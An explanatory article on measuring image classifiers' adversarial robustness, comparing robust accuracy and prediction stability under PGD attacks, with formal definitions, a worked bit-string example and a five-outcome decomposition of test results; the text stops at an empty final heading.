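# Robust accuracy and prediction stability under PGD attacks: how to measure both and what their difference shows

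## The two measurements and the attack behind them

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Small, deliberately chosen changes to the picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can change the label. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples and a classifier's resistance to them adversarial robustness. Robust accuracy and prediction stability both measure this resistance. Robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the classifier still gives the true label under attack. Prediction stability is the share on which it gives the same label as before the attack, whether or not that label is correct.

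For example, a classifier might label eight of ten unmodified test images correctly. An attacker then makes small changes to all ten. Five of the eight keep their correct label and three lose it. Of the two misclassified images, one keeps its wrong label and the other moves to a different wrong label. Robust accuracy is five out of ten, or 50%. Prediction stability is six out of ten, or 60%, because it also counts the image that kept its wrong label.

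The attacker beat the classifier on three images, and the classifier had already misclassified two others before the attack began. Someone who sees only the 50% could easily attribute all five errors to the attack.

### Scores, loss and budget

For an input image $x$, a classifier with $K$ possible labels computes $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits. The predicted label $f(x)$ is the one with the highest logit. The softmax formula, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The true label $y$ is the label given for the image in the test set.

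The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the classifier does on an image, given a label $y$:

$$L(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.55 it is about 0.60, and at 0.1 about 2.3. An attacker who wants a wrong label therefore tries to increase the loss, but a higher loss doesn't guarantee a wrong label. When the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.55, the loss grows more than fivefold, but the predicted label stays the same because no other label can have a probability above 0.45.

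The attacker also needs a limit, because anyone who can change a picture freely can replace a cat with a truck. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. The usual choice for images is the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single colour value. The standard example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 means that no colour value may change by more than 8 levels. (The budget is written as a fraction because most software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.) *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger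 photo collection. The leaderboard also has tracks for the $\ell_2$ norm, the straight-line distance between two images, with a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

These budgets are small so that the true label stays the same for every image the attacker can reach. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) shows that an attacker who may change every pixel value by more than half the scale can turn any image into a uniform grey square. No classifier could label that square correctly, so the test makes no sense with a budget that large.

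### Projected gradient descent

That 2017 paper also made projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard way to search for adversarial examples. PGD changes the image a little at a time, always in the direction that raises the loss, and puts it back inside the budget whenever it strays out. Each step follows one formula, here in the notation of *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) with slightly simpler symbols:

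$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^t} L(x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the clean image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $B_\epsilon(x)$ is the set of all valid images within the budget around $x$. For example, suppose one colour value is 100 in the clean image, the budget is 8 levels, and the step size is 2.

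1. The attacker starts from a random point inside the budget. The value may lie anywhere from 92 to 108; suppose it starts at 103.
2. The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_{x^t} L$ at the current image. This is a list of 3,072 numbers, one per colour value, and each number gives the direction and the rate at which the loss changes when that value changes.
3. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and moves every colour value by the full step size in that direction. If raising the value raises the loss, 103 becomes 105. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm there is no reason to move some values less than others, since only the largest change counts against the budget.
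4. The projection $\Pi$ puts any value that has left the allowed range back at the nearest edge. Two more upward steps would take the value to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108.
5. After a fixed number of steps the attacker stops and checks the predicted label. The attacker can then restart from a new random point, because a search that climbs from one place may get stuck where another would succeed.

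For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 when they trained their classifier against the attack, and twenty steps for their hardest test of it. The attacker needs complete knowledge of the classifier to compute the gradient, so this is called a white-box attack. The label $y$ in the formula is normally the true label. If the classifier already gets an image wrong, the tester has to choose whether to attack the true label or the predicted label.

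With several restarts, an image should count as broken if any run breaks it, since an attacker needs only one success per image. If two runs each break three of eight correctly classified images, and two images are broken by both, the count is four. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accordingly tell evaluators to compare attacks image by image instead of averaging each one over the dataset. The rule can overstate the attack's success when the classifier has a random component. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023), which presents a defence that may refuse an input, warns that even a clean image will probably be refused at some point if it is evaluated often enough. Counting the worst of many runs would then attribute random noise to the attack.

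### The four measures

For a test set of $n$ images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, write $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a term that is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the classifier labels correctly:

$$\text{Clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

Robust accuracy asks for the correct label everywhere inside the budget:

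$$\text{Robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)\big]$$

The clean image belongs to $B_\epsilon(x_i)$, so an image that the classifier gets wrong when clean cannot count towards robust accuracy, even if some perturbation corrects it. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Prediction stability has the same form, with the classifier's own clean answer in place of the true label:

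$$\text{Prediction stability} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = f(x_i) \text{ for every } x' \in B_\epsilon(x_i)\big]$$

This formula does not use the label $y_i$, so one can measure prediction stability on unlabelled images. It also means that a useless classifier can score perfectly. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving one fixed label to every image. Such a network has a prediction stability of 100%, although its robust accuracy is 10% on a test set with ten equally large classes.

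Attack success rate, finally, belongs to a particular attack. If $A(x)$ is the altered image that the attack returns, it is the share of correctly classified images that the attack makes the classifier get wrong:

$$\text{Attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(A(x_i)) \neq y_i\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}$$

In the ten-image example, clean accuracy is 80%, and the attack succeeds on three of the eight correctly classified images, a success rate of 37.5%. The measured robust accuracy is the clean accuracy multiplied by the fraction of attacks that fail: 0.80 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.50.

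Papers define "success rate" differently. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, count every image whose predicted label changes, whether or not the original prediction was correct, and divide by all images. Their rate for the example would be four out of ten, or 40%, which is one minus prediction stability. They chose this definition because robust accuracy mixes a classifier's initial performance with its resistance to attack, and they note that their rate equals one minus robust accuracy when clean accuracy is 100%.

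Clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to robust accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. In the survey *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same budget has slightly lower clean accuracy, 93.6%, but 75.28% robust accuracy.

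### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Robust accuracy and prediction stability are defined over every image inside the budget, which is far too many to check. Even if we count only whole-number colour values, a budget of 8 levels allows up to 17 choices for each of 3,072 values, so the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. A PGD attack with twenty restarts of a hundred steps tries about 2,000 of them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

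Finding one altered image within the budget that the model mislabels proves that the model is not robust on that test image, but a failed search doesn't prove that it is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that *no* attack works. Robust accuracy measured by running an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Certified methods, which prove that no adversarial example exists for a given image, give lower bounds that are often much too low.

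A measured value can be far from the true one. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with the perturbation budget held fixed, accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. On their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% with forty steps and a single start to 89.3% with a hundred steps and twenty restarts, again with a fixed budget.

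Mądry and colleagues still had reason to hope that PGD would give a close estimate of the true robust accuracy. For several images, they started it from 100,000 random points and found that the final loss values lay close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained the way theirs was, but PGD has overestimated the robustness of other defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes two improved versions of PGD, and ran it on 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but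 one model, and the drop was more than ten points for 13 of them. A CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues dropped only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. In contrast, a model by Pang and colleagues scored 89.48% against improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 0.00% against a targeted version with a different loss.

Croce and Hein trace one such failure to the loss function. When a classifier gives the true label a probability very near 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks towards zero, and the computer eventually rounds it to exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to move the image, so a zero gradient leaves the image where it is, and adding more steps does not help. They showed this on a model by Atzmon and colleagues by dividing all its logits by a constant, which made PGD far more effective without changing any predicted label. A plateau in accuracy as steps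 increase is therefore weak evidence of robustness, because a stalled attack also produces one. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* reports that accuracy barely fell between 100 and 1,000 steps of PGD, which is only partly reassuring for this reason.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more informative check. The evaluator modifies the defence so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure on the real defence is very weak evidence of robustness.

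The choice of attack still affects the robust accuracy measured on current models. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested one classifier for CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. They measured its robust accuracy at 44.06%, 39.59% and 38.81%, depending only on which version of improved PGD they ran.

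Prediction stability has the same weakness, since it also counts images for which the attack failed to find a perturbation that changes the prediction. If a stronger attack caused the model to misclassify one of the five images in the example that it still classifies correctly, robust accuracy would drop to 40% and prediction stability to 50%. If it instead changed the prediction on the misclassified image that the original attack left unchanged, robust accuracy would stay at 50% and prediction stability would fall to 50%, leaving no difference between them.

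### How much was wrong already?

PGD remains a standard tool, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes the usual practice as reporting accuracy under a fixed PGD attack alongside clean accuracy. It objects that the final accuracy doesn't show how a model fails during the attack, since one model may stay accurate for many steps while another fails at once. Robust accuracy alone also doesn't show how many images the model misclassified before the attack. The 38 robust CIFAR-100 models in Bunzel's survey have an average robust accuracy of 32.12% and an average clean accuracy of 66.61%, so on average they misclassified about a third of the test images before any attack.

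Low robust accuracy can include both errors caused by the attack and errors the classifier already made. Subtracting robust accuracy from clean accuracy gives the share of images that were classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly under it. In the ten-image example, five images are misclassified under attack, three because of the attack and two that were already wrong. Subtraction doesn't show that the attack changed the predicted label of one of those two but not the other. Detecting this requires comparing each image's label under attack with the label the classifier gave it before.

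## Choosing what counts as a successful attack

To decide whether an attack succeeded, the evaluator compares the label the classifier gives the altered input with one of three others: the label it gave the clean input, the true label of the clean input, or the true label of the altered input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found all three comparisons in the literature and named each. Papers often leave the choice implicit, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, so two papers can use the same words for different quantities.

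### Three comparisons

The classifier is $h$ (written $f$ in the earlier formulas), $c$ is the function that gives the true label of every possible input, $x$ is the clean input, and $x'$ is an altered input within the budget.

- **Prediction change:** the attack succeeds if $h(x') \neq h(x)$. The true label plays no part.
- **Corrupted instance:** the attack succeeds if $h(x') \neq c(x)$. The classifier receives a corrupted copy of $x$ and should still give the label of the original.
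- **Error region:** the attack succeeds if $h(x') \neq c(x')$. The attacker has to move the input to a place where the classifier and the truth disagree.

Each comparison gives a risk, which is the probability that a randomly drawn input has at least one successful perturbation within the budget:

$$\text{Risk}^{\text{PC}} = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : h(x') \neq h(x)\big]$$

$$\text{Risk}^{\text{CI}} = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : h(x') \neq c(x)\big]$$

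$$\text{Risk}^{\text{ER}} = \Pr_x\big[\exists\, x' \in B_\epsilon(x) : h(x') \neq c(x')\big]$$

Prediction stability is one minus the prediction-change risk, and robust accuracy is one minus the corrupted-instance risk, except that both measures use the share of a test set instead of a probability over all inputs. None of the measures defined so far corresponds to error-region risk. Computing it requires the true label of every altered input, but a test set has labels only for the clean inputs. Wang and colleagues call it "typically not measurable" for this reason.

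For each comparison, one can also measure how far an attacker must move an input before the attack succeeds, instead of fixing the budget and counting the inputs on which the attack succeeds. Diochnos and colleagues average this distance over all inputs and call the result robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines three such distances, one for each comparison.

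Learning theorists have other names for two of the definitions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) calls the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball", because a perfect classifier must give one label everywhere within the budget. It calls the error-region version "exact in the ball", because a perfect classifier must match the truth at every point within the budget.

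### When the three agree

Diochnos and colleagues give two conditions under which the definitions coincide. The first, initial correctness, is that the classifier is right on the clean input, so $h(x) = c(x)$. The second, truth proximity, is that no perturbation within the budget changes the true label, so $c(x) = c(x')$. If both hold, $h(x)$, $c(x)$ and $c(x')$ are the same label, and comparing $h(x')$ with any of them gives the same result.

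Initial correctness fails if, for example, the classifier labels an unmodified picture of a cat "dog". If the attacker's small changes leave it a picture of a cat, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions still agree, and both count the picture as a failure even before the attack. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, and says that the zero perturbation is already adversarial at such an input.

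Under the prediction-change definition, by contrast, the attack fails if the label stays "dog" for every perturbation within the budget, even though the classifier is wrong about every version of the picture. If some perturbation changes the label to "cat", the attack succeeds, even though the classifier is now right. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) asks whether we should then treat the original picture as the adversarial example and its correctly classified neighbour as the normal input. The prediction-change definition can't answer this because it doesn't use the true label.

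Now suppose that truth proximity fails. The classifier labels the clean picture of a cat correctly, but the attacker is allowed to change the picture so much that it really shows a dog, and the classifier then answers "dog". Under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions, the attack succeeds. Under the error-region definition it fails, because "dog" is the right answer for the new picture. If the classifier had kept answering "cat", the attack would have succeeded only under the error-region definition.

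So under the prediction-change definition, a successful attack is certain to be a misclassification only if both conditions hold. Under the corrupted-instance definition, truth proximity is enough. The error-region definition needs neither condition, but it requires the evaluator to know $c(x')$.

Evaluators choose the usual image budgets to keep truth proximity plausible, but initial correctness depends on the model and is easy to overlook. Diochnos and colleagues say that the definitions coincide for images that look alike to people, provided the classifier is also right on the originals. The same three researchers say more loosely in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) that they coincide in natural settings such as image classification. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise says that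 the three definitions "tend to be nearly equivalent".

How close prediction stability is to robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy. An input that counts towards robust accuracy also counts towards prediction stability, because its predicted label is correct everywhere within the budget and so never changes. Prediction stability can therefore exceed robust accuracy only because of inputs that the model misclassifies when clean. For a CIFAR-10 model with 93.6% clean accuracy, the two numbers can differ by at most 6.4 points. The robust CIFAR-100 models in Bunzel's survey average 66.61% clean accuracy, so their two numbers can differ by up to 33 points on average and can't safely be assumed to be "nearly equivalent".

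### Subtracting the original errors

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) builds both conditions into its definition of an adversarial perturbation. It compares the classifier with a reference classifier $g$, which for images is human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if the classifier agrees with $g$ on the clean input, $g$ gives the perturbed input the same label as the clean one, and the classifier's label changes. A disagreement with $g$ on the clean input counts as a standard classification error.

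To get a risk from this, they subtract the original error from the error under attack. Written with the same notation as before, and with $\delta$ for the perturbation, the risk is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\substack{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon \\ g(x+\delta) = g(x)}} \Big(\mathbf{1}\big[h(x+\delta) \neq g(x)\big] - \mathbf{1}\big[h(x) \neq g(x)\big]\Big)\right]$$

An input that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation adds nothing to the risk, because the subtracted term is 1. Any other input adds 1 if a permitted perturbation causes a misclassification and 0 otherwise. Without the requirement that $g$ keep its label, and with the test labels used in place of $g$, the formula reduces to clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, which is 30% in the earlier ten-image example. Suggala and colleagues also study this simpler version.

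The subtraction is safe only because the formula takes the maximum over all perturbations, including leaving the input unchanged. An actual attack returns one altered image per input, and the classifier may label that image correctly even if it misclassified the original. Suppose the attack in the ten-image example had corrected one of the two misclassified images. The classifier would then label six of the ten returned images correctly, an attacked accuracy of 60%. Subtracting this from the clean accuracy of 80% would give 20%, although the attack caused errors on three of the ten images (30%) that the classifier had labeled correctly.

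The definition also affects what one can prove. Several earlier papers concluded that robustness and clean accuracy must conflict. Suggala and colleagues prove that, under their definition, any classifier that minimises clean error plus a weighted adversarial risk is as accurate as possible, provided the reference classifier is too. Without the requirement about $g$, they could prove this only when the best possible labelling never changes within the budget.

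They illustrated the difference with points in two squares separated by a gap of width 2. Each square had a different majority label, shared by 70% of its points, so no classifier could get below 30% error. Linear classifiers trained with perturbations of up to 1, half the gap, reached 30% error. With larger perturbations and a heavy weight on robustness, the clean error rose above 30%.

### A case where every input can be counted

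Diochnos and colleagues compare the definitions in a setting simple enough for exact formulas, because nobody can check every altered version of a photograph. An input is a string of bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true label is the AND of certain bits, so it is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. The classifier is also an AND, though possibly of different bits. Learning theorists call such functions monotone conjunctions. The attacker's budget is the number of bits the attacker may flip.

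We calculated the following example and its figures ourselves. The true label is the AND of 2 bits. The model computes the AND of those 2 bits and 18 others, and the attacker may flip up to 5 bits. Only these 20 bits matter, so there are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ equally likely patterns. The model outputs 1 only when all 20 bits are 1.

The model's clean accuracy is 75.0%. The true label is 1 whenever both relevant bits are 1, whatever the other 18 are, which makes $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ patterns. Of these, the model gets only the all-ones pattern right. The other 786,432 patterns have true label 0, and the model gets them all right, for a total of 786,433 correct answers.

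**Prediction stability.** The attacker can change an answer of 0 to 1 only by flipping every zero in the pattern, which takes five flips or fewer if the pattern has at most five zeros. The all-ones pattern is easier still, since any one flip changes its answer to 0. The number of patterns with at most five zeros is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{20}{i} = 1 + 20 + 190 + 1{,}140 + 4{,}845 + 15{,}504 = 21{,}700$$

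The prediction never changes on the remaining 1,026,876 patterns, so prediction stability is 97.9%. Diochnos and colleagues' general formula for prediction-change risk gives the same result.

**Robust accuracy.** Of those 21,700 patterns, $\sum_{i=0}^{5} \binom{18}{i} = 12{,}616$ have both relevant bits equal to 1, with any zeros among the other 18 bits, so their true label is 1. The other 9,084 have true label 0, and the model classified them correctly before the attack. The attack makes the model misclassify these 9,084 patterns and the all-ones pattern. Subtracting these 9,085 from the 786,433 patterns it originally classified correctly leaves 777,348, a robust accuracy of 74.1%.

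Prediction stability exceeds robust accuracy by 249,528 patterns, or 23.8 points. These are the $262{,}144 - 12{,}616$ patterns with true label 1 and more than five zeros among the other 18 bits. They are stable errors, because the model wrongly answers 0 on each clean pattern and five flips cannot change that answer.

The attack turns a correct answer into a wrong one on only 0.87% of the inputs. Almost all the rest of the shortfall in robust accuracy comes from inputs the model got wrong before the attack. The 97.9% prediction stability is misleading on its own, because this model is hardly better than one that always answers 0. The 2.1% of answers that change are also a poor measure of damage, because on 12,615 of those 21,700 inputs, more than half, the attack changed a wrong answer to the right one.

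Under the error-region definition, by contrast, an attacker allowed five flips succeeds on every input. The model is wrong exactly where the 2 relevant bits are 1 and at least one of the other 18 is 0. The attacker can reach such a pattern from any input with at most three flips, two to set the relevant bits to 1 and one to set another bit to 0 if the other 18 are all 1.

| What counts as a success | Patterns | Share of all inputs |
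|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction change | 21,700 | 2.07% |
| Corrupted instance | 271,228 | 25.87% |
| Error region | 1,048,576 | 100% |
| Right when clean, differs from the original true label under attack | 9,085 | 0.87% |
| The same, but the true label must not change | 1 | 0.0001% |

The last row uses the definition of Suggala and colleagues, with the truth as the reference classifier. Only the all-ones pattern still counts as broken, because the attacker can flip one of the 18 irrelevant bits and make the model wrong without changing the true label. The other 9,084 broken patterns no longer count. The attacker could make the model answer 1 only by turning each of them into the all-ones pattern, whose true label is also 1, so the model was right about the altered input. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the change still counted against it.

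This happens because a budget of five flips is far too large for a truth that depends on two bits, just as an image budget is too large if it lets an attacker turn any photograph into a grey square. A model identical to the truth would have a robust accuracy of 0% here, since one or two flips are enough to change its answer on any input, while a model that always answers 0 would score 75%. The problem remains even with a budget of one flip. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that, with this budget and uniform inputs, always answering 0 has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the truth itself for every monotone conjunction. For the two-bit truth, the risk is 25% for always answering 0 and 75% for the truth itself.

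A model with 18 superfluous bits is an artificial choice, but learned models can show a similar split. Diochnos and colleagues trained models on strings of 100 bits with an algorithm called FIND-S, which starts with the AND of all 100 bits and drops any bit that is 0 in a training example labelled 1. When the truth was the AND of up to eight bits, the algorithm found it exactly. When the truth had 20 bits or more, an example labelled 1 was so rare that the 7,232 training examples almost always contained none, and the model usually kept all 100 bits. (It was still wrong on fewer than one clean input in 10,000, because nearly every input has true label 0.)

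For those models, the attacker needed about 50 flips on average under both the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. These two averages matched because the models made almost no clean errors. Under the error-region definition, the average was about half the number of bits in the truth, or roughly 10 flips for a 20-bit truth. It was much lower because the attacker could change the true label while the model still output 0. A second learning algorithm produced models with no more bits than the truth, and for truths of 20 bits or more, all three averages were nearly equal.

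### Which definition suits which purpose

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one of their three under which a successful attack is always a misclassification. They also use it to prove bounds that tie adversarial risk to clean error. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer it too. It suits an evaluator who needs the model to be right about altered inputs, including those whose true label has changed, and who can obtain the true label of any input, perhaps from a formula or a simulator. For images, a person would have to label every altered picture, so nothing close to a complete check is possible.

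Robust accuracy is the practical way to measure how well a model does its task under attack. It needs only the labels that come with the test set, and its results are correct as long as the budget is too small to change the true label. Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-instance comparison for their overall measure because a trivial network that always makes the same wrong prediction can count as robust under prediction change. They also observe that researchers usually use prediction change to test the robustness of one input and corrupted instance to report accuracy over a dataset, which may explain why both definitions are still used.

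Prediction stability suits evaluators who instead want to know whether small changes to the input will change what a deployed system does. Operators of such systems often have plenty of inputs but no labels, and stability can be measured without labels. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021) argue in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness* that robustness should be separate from accuracy in any case, and they accept that a classifier that always gives the same answer is then maximally robust. This position is reasonable if the evaluator also reports accuracy.

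The two properties together give a lower bound on accuracy under perturbation. Tibo and colleagues prove that accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs is at least the clean accuracy, minus the probability that a perturbation changes the true label, minus the probability that it changes the predicted label. With 90% clean accuracy, a 1% chance of changing the true label and a 4% chance of changing the prediction, accuracy on the perturbed inputs is at least 85%.

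The same reasoning works for an attacker who picks the worst perturbation. An input can count against robust accuracy only if the model got it wrong when clean or if some perturbation changes its prediction, so

$$\text{Robust accuracy} \geq \text{Clean accuracy} + \text{Prediction stability} - 1$$

For the 20-bit model, this gives a robust accuracy of at least 72.9%, and the true value is 74.1%. An operator who knows the clean accuracy from an earlier labelled test could use the inequality to estimate a minimum robust accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs of the same kind. That minimum would be guaranteed only if the prediction stability were exact or certified, not measured by running an attack.

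## Sorting test inputs into five outcomes

A tester can calculate every measure defined so far from three labels per test image: the true label, the label the classifier gave the clean image, and the label it gave the altered image the attack returned. Comparing these labels sorts each image into exactly one of five groups.

| Group | Clean image | Altered image | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | correct | correct | stays correct |
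| $B$ | correct | wrong | becomes wrong |
| $C$ | wrong | same wrong label | stable error |
| $D$ | wrong | correct | corrected error |
| $E$ | wrong | different wrong label | shifted error |

If a classifier has only two labels, group $E$ is always empty, because a wrong prediction that changes must become correct. In the formulas below, each letter stands for its group's share of the test set, so $A + B + C + D + E = 1$.

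*Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the same five sets. Its case 1 is $B$, case 2 is $A$, and cases 3 to 5 are $C$, $D$ and $E$. The paper extends *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which described the five cases in words. Both papers sorted training images, not test images, to explain why fast adversarial training, which attacks each training image with a single step, sometimes collapses. In a collapse, robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops almost to zero while clean accuracy hardly changes.

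### Every measure as a sum

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 images, 520 are in $A$, 280 in $B$, 120 in $C$, 30 in $D$ and 50 in $E$.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| Clean accuracy | $A + B$ | 80% |
| Clean error | $C + D + E$ | 20% |
| Robust accuracy | $A$ | 52% |
| Prediction stability | $A + C$ | 64% |
| Attacked accuracy | $A + D$ | 55% |
| Attack success rate | $B / (A + B)$ | 35% |

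Attacked accuracy includes the 30 corrected errors and robust accuracy does not, so the two differ by three points here. "Accuracy under PGD" could refer to either. Clean accuracy minus attacked accuracy is $B - D$, not $B$.

The measured $A$ and $C$ are upper estimates because a better search that keeps the old one's successes can move images from $A$ to $B$ and from $C$ to $D$ or $E$, but cannot move any back.

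The exact definitions cover every image within the budget, and only three of the five groups carry over to them. $A$ becomes the test images that are classified correctly everywhere in the budget, $B$ those that are classified correctly when clean but incorrectly somewhere in the budget, and $C$ those that keep the same wrong label everywhere. $D$ and $E$ overlap. If the classifier labels a clean picture of a cat "dog", one perturbation might change the label to "cat" and another might change it to "deer". The picture's group then depends on which perturbation the attack returns. $D$, $E$ and attacked accuracy are defined only with reference to an attack, although the sum $D + E$ can be defined without one.

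### What the difference contains

Subtracting robust accuracy from prediction stability leaves the stable errors:

$$\text{Prediction stability} - \text{Robust accuracy} = (A + C) - A = C$$

A share can't be negative, and $C$ is one part of the clean error $C + D + E$, so

$$0 \leq \text{Prediction stability} - \text{Robust accuracy} \leq 1 - \text{Clean accuracy}$$

These limits are a quick check on a table of results. If stability is below robust accuracy, or above it by more than the clean error, the numbers can't all come from the same images and the same attacked labels. (Passing the check doesn't prove that they do.)

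The difference is only part of the clean error: the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and whose predicted label the attack could not change. In the example, the difference is 12 points and the clean error is 20. The other 8 points are images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and labeled differently after it, usually with another wrong label.

If two of the groups swap sizes, so that 30 images are stable errors and 120 are corrected errors, clean accuracy is still 80% and robust accuracy still 52%. Stability falls from 64% to 55%, and the difference shrinks from 12 points to 3, although the number of clean errors is the same. A small difference can therefore mean that the classifier makes few errors or that its wrong predictions change easily under attack. Dividing the difference by the clean error rate distinguishes these cases, because it gives the share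 of wrong predictions that the attack left unchanged. That share is 60% in the original example and 15% after the swap.

The exchange also shows what goes wrong when someone uses attacked accuracy in place of robust accuracy:

$$\text{Prediction stability} - \text{Attacked accuracy} = (A + C) - (A + D) = C - D$$

This is 9 points in the original example and −9 after the exchange. It is negative whenever the attack corrects more errors than it leaves unchanged. This does happen. Gui and colleagues found that, during the training collapse, the single-step attack gave most of the misclassified training images their true label.

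In *Just Avoid Robust Inaccuracy*, Merkli, Bielik and colleagues define "robust inaccuracy" as a model being both robust and wrong on an input, and warn that it gives a false sense of safety. They train models to reduce it, then let a model abstain when its prediction isn't robust. In the example, abstaining without this training would reduce the error rate only slightly. If the classifier answered only when the attack failed to change its prediction, it would answer on the 640 images in $A$ and $C$ and get 120 of them wrong. Its error rate would fall from 20% to 18.75%, but it would refuse more than a third of the images.

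### What three numbers determine

Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and prediction stability together give

$$B = \text{Clean accuracy} - \text{Robust accuracy}$$

$$C = \text{Prediction stability} - \text{Robust accuracy}$$

$$D + E = 1 - \text{Clean accuracy} - \text{Prediction stability} + \text{Robust accuracy}$$

In the example, these are 28%, 12% and 8%. The three numbers don't separate corrected errors from shifted ones, because five shares that add up to one have four degrees of freedom. Attacked accuracy from the same run can serve as the fourth number. Subtracting robust accuracy from it gives $D = 55\% - 52\% = 3\%$, which leaves 5% for $E$. With only two labels, $E$ is zero and three numbers are enough.

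Stability separates the clean errors whose predicted label changed under attack from those whose label stayed the same. The formula for $B$ does not use stability.

If someone reports clean accuracy and stability but not robust accuracy, the formulas turn the earlier inequality into an equation:

$$\text{Robust accuracy} = \text{Clean accuracy} + \text{Prediction stability} - 1 + (D + E)$$

The inequality drops the last term, so it is tight when the attack changes none of the predictions that were wrong on clean inputs. In the example, the lower bound on robust accuracy is 44%, eight points below the measured 52%. For the classifier that computed the AND of 20 bits, the bound was 1.2 points too low because the attack could correct 12,615 of the classifier's errors, or 1.2% of all inputs.

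*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) applies the same bound to an attacker who replaces some training examples instead of altering the test input. If a learner's ordinary expected error is at most $\epsilon$ (here an error rate, not a budget) and the attacker can change its prediction on a random test point with probability at most $\sigma$, its expected error under attack is at most $\sigma + \epsilon$. This sum includes $D + E$ twice, once as ordinary errors and once as changed predictions.

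### Natural error and boundary error

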